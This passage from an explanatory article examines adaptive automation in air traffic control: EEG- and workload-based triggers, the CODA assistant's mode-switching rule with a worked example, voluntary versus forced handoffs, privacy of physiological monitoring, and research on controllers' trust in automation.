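At the high level of automation, software sent arriving aircraft their instructions and resolved most problems, so the controllers mainly watched. At the low level, they had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts themselves. The display highlighted predicted conflicts and any aircraft they had not looked at recently. The software also enlarged the sector and asked questions about the traffic to keep them engaged. Every five minutes, it set the level according to whether the EEG had mostly indicated high or low vigilance.

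The average vigilance score fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes under fixed high automation, and by 21.4% under adaptive automation. The share of time that the software classified as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that the controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner. Their own ratings of workload and mind-wandering did not differ significantly.

The software's training to recognise low vigilance is a weak point. The researchers had each controller monitor traffic for 15 minutes and assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. A score trained on that assumption may partly reflect how long someone has been sitting there. Four of the researchers also worked for BrainSigns, a company that took part in the 2016 experiment too, so a replication by another group would be useful.

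The experiment didn't compare EEG-triggered switching with random switching, either. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that random switching would also help, though less. The experiment is fairly good evidence that doing some of the work keeps controllers engaged, but much weaker evidence that the EEG-triggered switches came at the right moments. A timetable that gave controllers ten minutes of manual work every half hour might do as well. The researchers also had no measure of the controllers' performance, because the software was doing most of the work, so the effect on safety is unknown.

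### When the rules point in opposite directions

The two EEG experiments used rules that can conflict. The Toulouse experiment gave more help when workload was high and none when it was low. The Italian experiment allowed full automation when vigilance was high and reduced automation when it was low. Applying both rules to the same controller gives the following results.

| Situation | Workload rule | Vigilance rule |
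|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic, alert controller | More automation | More automation |
| Light traffic, drowsy controller | Less automation | Less automation |
| Heavy traffic, inattentive controller | More automation | Less automation |
| Light traffic, alert controller | Less automation | More automation |

The two kinds of trigger conflict most dangerously when traffic is heavy and the controller is inattentive. Returning work to the controller could overload them, but leaving it with the machine relies on an inattentive person to check the machine.

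The disagreement over light traffic matters because full automation for an alert controller with little to do creates the monotony that lowered vigilance in the Italian experiment. The vigilance rule could then produce a cycle in which the controller becomes drowsy, gets work back, becomes alert and loses the work again.

Combining all the body signals into one score can hide this conflict. CODA estimates the controller's condition from workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness, and a higher score means a greater need for support. A drowsy controller could therefore get more automation from CODA and less from the Italian system. Veyrié and colleagues make a mistake less dangerous by limiting CODA to routine tasks and leaving separation and conflict resolution entirely to the controller.

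A controller who clearly needs more automation is in a poor state to supervise it. If the software moves from level 5 to level 6 because the controller is overloaded, the controller no longer has to approve each clearance but has to catch the bad ones before the countdown ends, while still short of attention. This makes the veto least reliable when the software is doing the most work. The first Delft experiment also suggests that handing over flights may bring less relief than expected, because the controllers' workload ratings did not fall when the computer managed more of the traffic.

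A better rule would use the traffic to determine how much help the sector needs and the controller's condition to determine what kind. A controller who is strained but alert could give up tasks that need little checking, such as routine transfers to the next sector. This fits Kaber's finding that people adapt better to changes in the acting stage than in the deciding stage. A drowsy controller in light traffic could get some work back.

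An exhausted controller in heavy traffic needs help from other people. A supervisor can add a colleague, split the sector or ask flow managers to limit incoming traffic. Changing the level of automation could give the supervisor time to arrange this, but it would not solve the problem.

### Switching automatically or asking first

A trigger can switch the automation directly or prompt the controller to switch it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) treats who invokes the automation and which functions it takes over as separate design decisions.

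*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods at a US Army laboratory. The 24 participants were Army pilots, and their tasks resembled cockpit work: watching warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. The results therefore apply only loosely to controllers.

The researchers used a model that assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. When the score became too high or too low, the software either reassigned a task (a forced handoff) or lit a switch and let the pilot decide (a voluntary handoff). In the forced condition, the pilots could not take a task back. The trigger did not use body sensors, and the researchers considered it technically infeasible at present to turn noisy body signals into reliable commands, a more cautious view than the two EEG teams took.

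The researchers periodically froze the simulation and tested the pilots' understanding of the situation. On a scale from 0 to 1, pilots averaged 0.85 with voluntary handoffs and 0.70 with forced ones. When an extra panel explained the automation's state and thresholds, the averages were 0.82 and 0.57. The handoff method had no significant overall effect on workload, so asking pilots about a handoff did not appear to burden them much.

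The gain in understanding may be smaller than it looks, because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and pilots who had pressed the switches themselves had an advantage in answering it. Pilots also scored lower with voluntary handoffs on questions about the immediate state of the display (0.51 against 0.62 without the panel, and 0.60 against 0.66 with it). Voluntary handoffs may help people remember who is doing what but take some attention away from the task itself.

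Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs by default and forced ones only in emergencies, which seems reasonable. Their advice to hide the explanatory panel is harder to accept. They write that pilots anticipated events better without the panel, but their figures show better anticipation with it (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36).

### Why a reactive trigger comes late

A reactive trigger needs evidence that something has already changed, and collecting that evidence takes time. The Toulouse experiment, for example, used a 30-second average. Suppose the threshold is 0.48, the mean in that experiment. If the workload index jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the average rises steadily and crosses the threshold after 14 seconds. If the index jumps only to 0.5, crossing takes 28 seconds. Averaging over a shorter period would reduce the delay but cause more false alarms.

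The Italian system was slower. If "mostly low" vigilance means low for more than half of a five-minute period, a lasting drop takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes to change the level, depending on when in the period the drop begins. An airliner at 480 knots covers 60 nautical miles in 7.5 minutes. The delay may be acceptable when attention fades over half an hour, but it is far too long for a sudden conflict.

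The controller, who is already busy, then has to notice the change and work out what the software is now doing. A request for approval adds to this work.

A predictive trigger could make the change beforehand, while the controller still has time to prepare. Flight plans and radar tracks already show much of the traffic that will soon enter a sector, so CODA uses short-term forecasts as well as current values. But the trigger also requires a prediction of how much work that traffic will create for the particular controller, and how the controller will respond.

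The Army system could project workload five seconds ahead because the simulation's script contained the upcoming tasks. A real shift has no such script, and a pilot may ask to divert or a thunderstorm may close a route.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, show what predicting the person might involve. Their example is a car, but the method could apply elsewhere:

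- Simulate a person's perception, decisions and actions in detail.
- Have software learn a simpler model from signs that the automation could observe, such as where the person is looking.
- Calculate whether the automation has a strategy that stays safe whatever the simplified person does.
- Test that strategy against the detailed simulation, and improve the simpler model if the strategy fails.

The safety guarantee covers only behaviour that the simpler model includes. The researchers had not yet applied the improvement loop from the last step in their driving example. A method like this would need data from real controllers before anyone relied on it in a control centre.

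Hajnorouzi and colleagues also give a good reason for early warning. If a car detects an inattentive driver early, a slight alert may be enough, but later, emergency braking may be the only option. Similarly, a control centre supervisor can open another sector twenty minutes before a traffic peak, but two minutes before a collision there may be time only for an urgent instruction. The drawback of acting early is that some predicted peaks never arrive, leaving the controller with too much automation and too little to do.

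### Privacy and consent

Traffic triggers need no personal data, but body sensors can reveal fatigue, stress and drowsiness. In both EEG experiments, participants volunteered and gave written consent. Aricò and colleagues also promised to release only aggregate information. Di Flumeri and colleagues explained the full purpose of their experiment only afterwards, which can be justified in research but would be hard to defend in a workplace.

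An employee's consent is also less free than a volunteer's. A controller may worry that refusing to wear a sensor will look like hiding something, or that agreeing will lead to a medical review after a few bad readings. Veyrié and colleagues state that CODA's estimate indicates a need for support and is not a clinical or fitness-for-duty label. That limit is sensible, but it does not by itself prevent an employer from using the estimate in another way.

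Investigators may need the data to explain why authority moved before an accident, although deleting it straight away would protect controllers best. Veyrié and colleagues consider CODA's ability to log which measure crossed which threshold an advantage. The same log could record that a controller appeared drowsy ten minutes before a loss of separation. Under just culture, such a record should help investigators understand the event without being used to punish the controller. Controllers would need firm rules on who can see it and for how long.

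A controller should also be able to decline monitoring by sensors without losing useful help. CODA partly allows this, since it can work from traffic and task load alone when an estimate of the controller's condition is missing or unreliable. Without that estimate, however, it never enters its most proactive mode, so a controller who refuses monitoring gives up the strongest support.

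## A complete trigger rule, worked through: the CODA assistant

The European project CODA combined traffic, task load and the controller's condition in a single trigger rule. Veyrié and colleagues published the rule in enough detail to work through by hand, and working through it reveals two problems that are easy to miss on a first reading.

### What each mode lets the machine do

CODA has three modes. In Manual, the software monitors and provides information, and the controller distributes all the tasks. In Proactive-Light, CODA offers to take a particular task and waits for the controller's approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task, notifies the controller immediately and allows a short time for a veto. On Sheridan's scale, Proactive-Light is roughly level 5 and Proactive-Strong roughly level 6.

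Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. They expected controllers to lose track of more than three, and an on-off switch could not separate offering help from starting to help. They describe CODA as a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation because the controller can also select Manual, refuse an offer or take a task back.

When CODA takes a task, the task moves to CODA's side of the screen, with a short reason and a way to reclaim it. This does not authorize CODA to issue clearances that affect separation or to talk freely to pilots.

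A task is eligible only if it meets five conditions:

- It does not create, change or replace a safety-critical clearance.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on separation.
- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it and reverse it.
- The traffic, radio and coordination situation leaves no doubt that delegating it is appropriate.

Typical tasks for CODA to take over are a change of transponder code (the code that identifies a flight on radar), a standard arrival route, routine weather information and the preparation of a handover. CODA may never take over turns, level changes or speed changes for separation or queueing. Holding clearances, emergencies, and the detection and resolution of conflicts also stay with the controller. If a flight is in a suspected conflict, the controller handles all tasks for it, even routine ones.

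Two tasks can involve the same instruction to the pilot, yet only one may be eligible. Slowing a flight by 20 knots is eligible if the purpose is to smooth the flow of arrivals and no other aircraft is near. The task is off limits if the controller wants to keep the flight behind another one.

This makes sense as a safety principle, but it is hard to program because often only the controller knows the purpose of an instruction. CODA can exclude flights in a detected conflict, but it cannot tell when a controller is delaying an instruction to keep options open or watching two aircraft that are not yet in conflict. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that CODA does not fully represent such plans. They rely on the controller to reject, veto or reclaim the task, so maintaining the boundary depends partly on the controller having time to intervene.

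### How the rule chooses a mode

The rule uses three indices: traffic (T), task load (L) and mental state (M). Each gets a score of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) for the present and another for the near future. A high mental-state score means the controller needs more support. The estimate of current mental state comes from body sensors like those in the experiments described earlier.

The calculation has five steps:

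1. For each index, combine the current and predicted scores into a weighted average. For traffic this is S_T = w_c × T_c + w_p × T_p, where the two weights add up to 1.
2. Take the highest of the three averages as the overall score, S = max(S_T, S_L, S_M).
3. Compare S with the thresholds. Each step up has a rising threshold, and the step back down has a separate one. In the example below, the falling threshold is the lower of the two.
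4. Change the mode only if S has stayed beyond the threshold for a minimum time, the dwell time. The dwell time for stepping down is at least as long as the one for stepping up.
5. Allow Proactive-Strong only if the software has enough confidence in its mental-state estimate. If the estimate is missing or doubtful, leave M out of step 2.

Engineers use the term hysteresis for the gap between a rising and a falling threshold. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that the boiler does not start and stop at every small change around 20.

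Veyrié and colleagues do not specify the weights, thresholds or dwell times, so all the numbers in this example are invented. The current score has a weight of 0.6 and the predicted score 0.4. CODA steps up to Proactive-Light at 2.0 and back down to Manual at 1.5. It steps up to Proactive-Strong at 2.6 and back down at 2.1. It takes one reading a minute, and needs two readings in a row to step up and three to step down. Each cell gives the current score, the predicted score and, in brackets, their weighted average.

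| Minute | Traffic | Task load | Mental state | S | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 (1.4) | 1, 1 (1.0) | 1, 1 (1.0) | 1.4 | Manual |
| 1 | 2, 3 (2.4) | 1, 2 (1.4) | 1, 1 (1.0) | 2.4 | Manual |
| 2 | 2, 3 (2.4) | 2, 2 (2.0) | 1, 2 (1.4) | 2.4 | Proactive-Light |
| 3 | 3, 3 (3.0) | 2, 3 (2.4) | 2, 2 (2.0) | 3.0 | Proactive-Light |
| 4 | 3, 3 (3.0) | 3, 3 (3.0) | 2, 3 (2.4) | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong |
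| 5 | 3, 2 (2.6) | 3, 2 (2.6) | 2, 2 (2.0) | 2.6 | Proactive-Strong |
| 6 | 2, 2 (2.0) | 2, 2 (2.0) | 2, 2 (2.0) | 2.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 7 | 2, 1 (1.6) | 2, 1 (1.6) | 2, 2 (2.0) | 2.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 8 | 2, 1 (1.6) | 1, 1 (1.0) | 2, 1 (1.6) | 1.6 | Proactive-Light |
| 9 | 1, 1 (1.0) | 1, 1 (1.0) | 2, 1 (1.6) | 1.6 | Proactive-Light |

In minute 1 the score is already high enough for Proactive-Light, but CODA waits for a second reading before switching. When the score falls, it waits for three readings, so Proactive-Strong lasts until minute 8 although the peak is over by minute 6. In minute 9 almost no work remains, and only the mental-state score keeps CODA out of Manual.

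The weights determine how early the assistant offers help. With these weights, low traffic now and high traffic in the forecast give 1.8, which is not enough for Proactive-Light. Equal weights would give 2.0, and the assistant could start offering help before traffic increased. However, it would also make more offers for peaks that never come.

To see what the second threshold does, suppose current traffic stays at 2 while the forecast alternates between 1 and 2 because one flight's estimated entry time keeps moving in and out of the forecast period. The other indices stay at 1, so S alternates between 1.6 and 2.0. With a single threshold at 2.0 and no dwell times, CODA would offer help one minute and withdraw it the next as the forecast changed.

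Dwell times alone would stop this fast flicker, but not a slower one. If each forecast value lasted four minutes, CODA would still change mode every four minutes. With a separate falling threshold of 1.5, a score of 1.6 is too high to end Proactive-Light, so CODA stays in that mode throughout.

### When mental state alone raises the mode

Veyrié and colleagues write that a high mental-state score can support a step up when traffic or task load also indicates demand. But their formula takes the highest of the three index averages, so one high index is enough.

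On a quiet night, a drowsy controller might score 1 for traffic and task load and 3 for mental state, both now and in the forecast. S is then 3.0. If the software's estimate has high confidence, CODA moves to Proactive-Light and then to Proactive-Strong. The harm is limited because there are few routine tasks for CODA to take over, but those tasks may be keeping the controller awake.

The condition for Proactive-Strong is also odd, because it depends on the software's confidence in the estimate, whatever the estimate's value. In the worked example, CODA would have entered Proactive-Strong in minute 4 even if the controller had scored 1 for mental state throughout, as long as confidence in that score was high. A controller who is coping well can therefore get the most forceful help because the sensors are working well enough to produce a confident estimate.

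The forecast of mental state also overlaps with the forecast of traffic. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) defines workload as the mental resources that the traffic demands divided by those the controller has available. It expresses both as a number of flights, with demand adjusted for complexity. The available resources start at 1.3 times the sector's peak capacity, fall with fatigue and rise temporarily under stress. In a sector with a peak capacity of 20, a fresh controller would have 26 units. Traffic that demands 24 units would be manageable at first, but would count as overload once fatigue had reduced the available resources to 22.

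The prototype of this model takes only the list of flights and the time as inputs, according to CODA's *D6.2 Description of the final validation platform* (2025). An expected traffic peak can therefore raise two of the three indices, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the controller will struggle. When the controller delegates a flight, the model recalculates without it, so accepting help lowers the predicted need for help. The gap between the thresholds also keeps a small drop in this prediction from ending the help that caused it.

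A simple fix would be to count mental state only when traffic or task load has reached some minimum. The rule would then match the written explanation, and the drowsy controller would keep their few tasks.

### When the sensor fails

The second problem arises when the mental-state estimate is lost. Veyrié and colleagues explain that each centre can configure whether CODA may then still use Proactive-Light or must stay in Manual. The printed rule for stepping up to Proactive-Light fits this explanation, because it works without the estimate. But the printed rule for stepping down returns CODA from Proactive-Light to Manual if the estimate "becomes unavailable/low-confidence", however heavy the traffic is.

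Suppose an electrode slips during a traffic peak while CODA is in Proactive-Strong. CODA drops to Proactive-Light and then, because the estimate is still missing, to Manual. Traffic is high, so after two readings it returns to Proactive-Light. If CODA steps down whenever the estimate is missing, it then goes straight back to Manual and repeats the cycle until somebody fixes the electrode, which is the flicker that the thresholds and dwell times are meant to prevent.

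On a more generous reading, "becomes" refers only to the moment of the loss, so the controller would lose all help once and get part of it back a little later. The help would still disappear at a bad moment, for a reason unrelated to the traffic.

Either policy in the explanation would work if the centre applied it consistently. A centre that accepts Proactive-Light without the estimate should delete the extra condition for stepping down. If it wants Manual whenever the estimate is missing, it should add the same condition for stepping up.

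### From 729 states to a few readable rules

Each of the three indices has a current and a predicted score, and each score has three levels, so there are 3^6, or 729, possible states, too many for any controller to learn as a list. Veyrié and colleagues therefore also trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the six scores that ends in a decision to increase the automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

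They limited the tree's depth to about four questions. If each question has two possible answers, the tree has at most 16 end points, and each covers 46 states on average. Each path through the tree is then a short rule, such as increasing automation because traffic is high now or soon will be. Designers can read and debate these rules and block the unsafe ones before anyone uses the system, and the controller's screen can show the same rule as an explanation. But four questions can involve at most four of the six scores, so every path leaves out at least two.

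A tree makes the policy readable, but a computer could also check the threshold rule in all 729 states. With the invented numbers above, S reaches the threshold for Proactive-Light in 665 states, 80 of them through mental state alone. A real sector probably spends most of its time in the quiet states, but the count shows how easily taking the maximum of three indices produces a high score. A designer who saw the 80 states would probably notice the missing condition.

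The team also used short online questionnaires to collect 215 judgements about which of the three actions was appropriate for a given combination of traffic, task load and mental state. The respondents were project partners, engineering students, student controllers and expert controllers. Their judgements covered at most 215 of the 729 states. Veyrié and colleagues treat them as preliminary material for adjusting thresholds, which seems right. A project partner's opinion that automation should increase in some state is weak evidence that a working controller would want it to, and no evidence that the increase would make traffic safer.

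### What controllers wanted changed

Controllers had more influence on the design through three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, between November 2023 and October 2024. Four researchers led the discussions, and the 13 participants were eight expert controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students. The experts were all ENAC instructors with more than 15 years of experience. Four of them attended the first workshop and two attended each of the others.

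The prototype's veto window for Proactive-Strong was 5 seconds. At the last workshop, the controllers found this much too short and suggested 10 seconds or, better still, 15. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time until CODA had started on it.

The second request seems more useful than the first. Fifteen seconds would not help a controller who spends 40 seconds on the radio with a pilot, as in the earlier example of the sick passenger. The second request would let the controller reclaim a task until work on it begins, however long ago it was announced, so a task not due for three minutes could be reclaimed at any point in those three minutes. Veyrié and colleagues adopted both ideas as requirements. Once CODA has carried out the action, the controller can only correct the result through normal procedures.

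The controllers also wanted warning of mode changes. They asked for a colour-coded time bar showing five or six minutes into the past and the future, because a change of mode affects plans they make about five minutes ahead. They described three minutes as uncomfortable.

This wish is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. CODA's simulation platform forecasts five minutes ahead, so if the rule waits two minutes to confirm a peak that appears at the far edge of the forecast, only three minutes of warning remain. A shorter dwell time would give more warning but would also announce more changes that never happen. A longer forecast would also give more warning but would be less certain. It is therefore difficult to have steady modes, early notice and few false alarms all at once, and the workshops did not test how controllers would balance them.

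The controllers also wanted a plain fatigue alert instead of a running display of their mental state, with details only on request. They wanted CODA's actions marked on the radar screen, next to whatever had changed, and the supervisor alerted when a controller was overloaded or exhausted. They did not want to lose time checking CODA's work, and they recommended using the assistant in moderation to keep their skills.

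All of this is informed opinion from a small group. Two instructors suggested the figures of 10 and 15 seconds in a meeting, and nobody measured how long a controller needs to notice, understand and veto a proposal during heavy traffic. The figures are therefore starting points for an experiment.

### A simulation with a human behind the machine

CODA also ran a simulation with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes three traffic patterns: a steady build-up, a gradual decline after a busy period, and two sharp peaks with calmer traffic between them. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, CODA assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

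The system in this simulation differed from the published rule. It delegated whole flights because technical constraints ruled out delegating separate tasks. Under CODA's plan for the exercise, proposals would come between five and two minutes before a flight entered the sector, and a "simple algorithm" would choose when to activate the assistant. Extracting data from the simulator in real time made it unstable, so the team did without a live link and built a tablet application to record the controller's actions separately. A second controller at another console played the artificial intelligence.

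Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. The number of flights passing through the sector did not change measurably. Mental workload did not change significantly either, which Bonelli attributes to the time needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the flights the assistant was managing. CODA's announcement of the final results nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. Bonelli's account deserves more weight because it is more detailed, and it agrees with the workload ratings in the first Delft experiment.

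The reduction in conflicts is encouraging, but a second qualified controller was managing some of the traffic. That alone could explain fewer conflicts at the peaks, even if the assistant had offered help at bad times. The result supports sharing traffic with a competent partner, but it provides no evidence that software would be as competent and little evidence that the trigger was well timed.

Forecasts of the controller's workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but forecasts of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time to be a good basis for deciding when to change mode. Cañas and colleagues likewise say their simulation results only partly validated the model's initial parameters.

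The project rates its system at technology readiness level 2 out of nine, which means researchers are still working out the concept. The combination of thresholds, dwell times and confidence gate still needs testing with controllers, as do the boundary between eligible and forbidden tasks, the longer veto window and the five-minute preview. Veyrié and colleagues propose comparing CODA with fixed modes. Like the EEG experiments, that comparison would also need a group that gets the same amount of help at random times.

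## Trust as a condition for shifting authority

CODA's rule does not include trust, although the degree of trust was the only example Kistan and colleagues gave of a condition that should shift authority. Trust is an appealing trigger because people already give more authority to those they trust, as when an instructor lets a promising trainee handle more of the traffic. Trust in software would work as a trigger only if a control centre could measure it during a shift, and if controllers who trust the software more were also safer when it fails.

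### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. A controller using a conflict detection tool is in this position because they cannot recheck every trajectory and may have to answer for a conflict the tool misses.

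Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that attitude. Kistan and colleagues relate it to reliability, which engineers can test. Trust exists only in the person's mind, so it can change overnight while the software stays the same. Comparing the two gives three cases:

- Overtrust: trust is greater than trustworthiness.
- Distrust: trust is less than trustworthiness.
- Calibrated trust: trust equals trustworthiness.

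Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of overtrust. Its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who distrusted automatic equipment, rejected it and so lost its benefits.

The three comparisons are less exact than they look, because they depend on measuring trust and trustworthiness on the same scale. If a controller rates their trust in a tool at 8 out of 10 and the tool finds 97% of conflicts, it is unclear whether the controller trusts it too much or too little.

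A single score also does not show two properties of trust that Lee and See describe. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If a controller would give 7 out of 10 both to a tool that is right 80% of the time and to one that is right 99% of the time, the controller's trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a controller may trust software with level flights but not with climbing ones, and with neither during a thunderstorm.

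Reliance is behaviour, and it can occur without trust. A controller with twenty aircraft and a crowded frequency may hand six to software they consider mediocre because they cannot manage all twenty. Operators may also trust automation but not use it. Lee and See mention operators who intend to use an automatic function they trust but have no time to switch it on. A controller might likewise trust the computer with a flight but keep the flight because delegating it would take longer than giving the one clearance it needs.

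Kistan and colleagues hypothesize that reliance grows with workload, task complexity and convenience, while trust grows with good performance, explanations and meaningful error reports. If they are right, heavy reliance on a busy morning may result more from the traffic than from the controller's trust in the software.

### Earned trust and the assessment of the controller

The phrase "earned levels of trust" comes from the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a research agenda that NASA requested. Its committee wanted a method for matching a system's authority and responsibility to the trust it has earned. One possibility was graduated authority, in which people supervise a system less as it shows more competence. Another was third-party trust, in which developers, other users or an agency vouch for the system. The committee proposed both for research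 but did not test them.

According to the committee, a system's authority should be proportional to both its trustworthiness and the trust it has earned from the people concerned. A sensible way to apply both conditions is to grant the lower of the two levels they support. If tests support level 6 but controllers would accept only level 4, or the reverse, the software gets level 4. A trigger based only on the degree of trust could grant level 6 even when tests support only level 4.

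The committee thought trust would be difficult to calibrate because doing so would require comparable measures of trust and trustworthiness. A technical assessment might not be enough to determine trustworthiness, just as it is not always enough to determine risk.

In the same agenda, the committee wrote that software may need to monitor people's workload and performance to shift tasks, and that people may need to monitor the software. It also suggested that fatigue, risk and surprise could affect who does what.

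Authority can be transferred back to the controller only if the controller is able to take it. If the software gives a clumsy clearance at the end of a long traffic peak, the controller may suddenly stop trusting it. A trigger based only on trust would then return all the flights at once to someone who may be too tired to handle them.

Control centres already assess their staff, but slowly. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers' trust in an unfamiliar colleague starts from the training and validation that qualified the colleague for the job. In the United Kingdom, controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their validation. Validation shows that a controller can run the sector, but not that they are alert at a given moment. Software that hands flights back to a controller would need evidence of both competence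 and alertness.

### Measuring trust during a shift

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) paused a simulation every three minutes so that participants could rate their trust, workload, fatigue and engagement from 1 to 10. The quick trust ratings agreed reasonably well with a longer questionnaire given afterwards. But Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge self-reports may not be feasible in operations. Controllers might also adjust their ratings if they knew that a high rating would give the software more authority, so as to get the level of authority they wanted it to have.

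Reliance is easier to record, because software can log whether a controller accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. The log doesn't show whether the controller was right to accept. In an invented case, two controllers each receive 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are faulty.

| | Good proposals accepted | Faulty proposals accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 86 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 92% |
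| Second controller | 72 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 73% |

If the centre treated acceptance as trust, it would give the software more authority with the first controller, who misses most of the software's faults. The second controller wastes 18 good proposals but is a much better check on the software. To tell the two apart, the centre must know which proposals were faulty, and it can arrange that only by planting faults in a simulator.

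Body signals are a poor guide to trust. A controller who stops looking at the computer's flights may trust the computer, be tired, or be busy with a difficult crossing elsewhere. Griffiths and colleagues note doubts about how well physiological measures indicate mental states in general, though they recommend more work on eye tracking and heart-rate variability.

None of these measures of trust would work well as a live trigger for transferring authority, but questionnaires and simulator sessions could still track trust reasonably well over weeks or months.

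### Does trust predict who catches a failure?

Griffiths and colleagues ran two experiments in Western Australia to test whether trust predicts performance after automation fails. Students managed a simulated sector while software helped with conflicts. The researchers measured whether and how quickly the students caught conflicts the software missed, then compared the results with trust ratings the students had given a few minutes earlier.

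In the earlier experiment, reported in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), the software resolved conflicts by itself. When students with average or high trust trusted the software more than usual, they responded more slowly to the next conflict it missed. Among students with high trust, the delay was about 10 seconds for each extra point on the trust scale. Workload had no effect. These results seemed to suggest reducing automation when trust rises.

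The 2025 experiment repeated this with 204 students. Half used the same software as before. The other half used a simpler aid, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths and left the students to decide which pairs were real conflicts. Each student faced 30 conflicts over 90 minutes, and the automation missed six of them. Students with the fuller automation trusted it more and took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, although they did not catch significantly fewer of them.

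The earlier effect of trust did not reappear. Among students with the fuller automation, trust predicted neither speed nor accuracy. But when the researchers combined both groups, students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average. The table gives the combined results, and its last column applies them to an imaginary student who normally catches 60% of missed conflicts.

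| One point above the student's own average in | Odds of catching a missed conflict | Example, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 46% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 52% |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 67% |

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students whose trust rose may have learned to predict when the aid would be right. That would be calibrated trust, and it would explain why the effect was clearest with the simpler aid. Alternatively, students who were following the traffic well may have both trusted the aid more and caught more of its misses, without either causing the other. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it.

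The main problem for a designer is that the two results point in different directions. The 2022 result suggests reducing automation when trust rises, while the 2025 result gives no reason to do so and might even suggest increasing it. The other ratings were also inconsistent. Workload mattered only in the second experiment, and in the first, extra fatigue sped up the least tired students.

The participants were also students, using automation that missed one conflict in five. They had to catch individual conflicts but never had to take over the whole sector. Professional controllers with a better tool might behave differently, so the experiments do not establish how trust affects safety in a real centre. They are still a good reason not to base a trigger on either result yet.

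### Advice that resembles the controller's own

The European project MAHALO examined whether controllers respond better to software that solves conflicts the way they would. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that proposed a turn to resolve each conflict.

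Some proposals followed the controller's own habits, some followed the group's, and others came from an algorithm that ignored habits and tried to keep aircraft separated with as little detour as possible. The amount of explanation also varied. The display showed the new heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written reason.

In Sweden, controllers agreed with the personal advice more than with the group's advice in one conflict, and more than with the algorithm's advice in the other. In one of the two Italian conflicts, however, controllers there preferred the algorithm's advice to the personal advice. The personal models may have been too weak for a fair test. The researchers had too little data to train them by machine learning, so they built each one from patterns in the controller's repeated solutions to the same conflict, with six samples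 per conflict.

The software's target distance between the aircraft mattered more consistently. In the other Italian conflict, the target was 7.7 nautical miles. With the full explanation on screen, the median change to the distance was zero among controllers whose usual margin was close to the target and 2.57 miles among the others.

More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and in some cases agreement fell. Westin and colleagues think this was because the explanation revealed the intended distance, so controllers with other preferences could object more easily. They conclude that an explanation should help a controller make an informed choice, including the choice to refuse. Such explanations help calibrate trust, but these results give little reason to expect that they will lead controllers to give software more authority.

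An earlier study by Hilburn and colleagues tested resemblance more directly by presenting 16 controllers with their own past solutions, disguised as machine advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often, and responded to it faster, than advice that differed from their own solutions.

Neither result is direct evidence about trust. MAHALO measured acceptance, agreement and understanding, and a controller can agree with a proposal because it is familiar. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because they did not match the controllers' own strategy. A trigger based on acceptance would therefore favour software that imitates the controller over software that finds better solutions.

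Imitation may also make the controller less likely to catch the software's errors. If a controller tends to start descents too late and the software has learned the same habit, its late descents will look normal to that controller. The software would then gain authority in the situations where a second opinion would be most useful.

Stefano Bonelli, who coordinated MAHALO, says in CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* that controllers will not use a system they do not trust. The project's own findings suggest a weaker effect, since controllers were open to using the software but reluctant to act on its output without inspecting it first. Checking the output is a reasonable way to use a tool they only partly trust.

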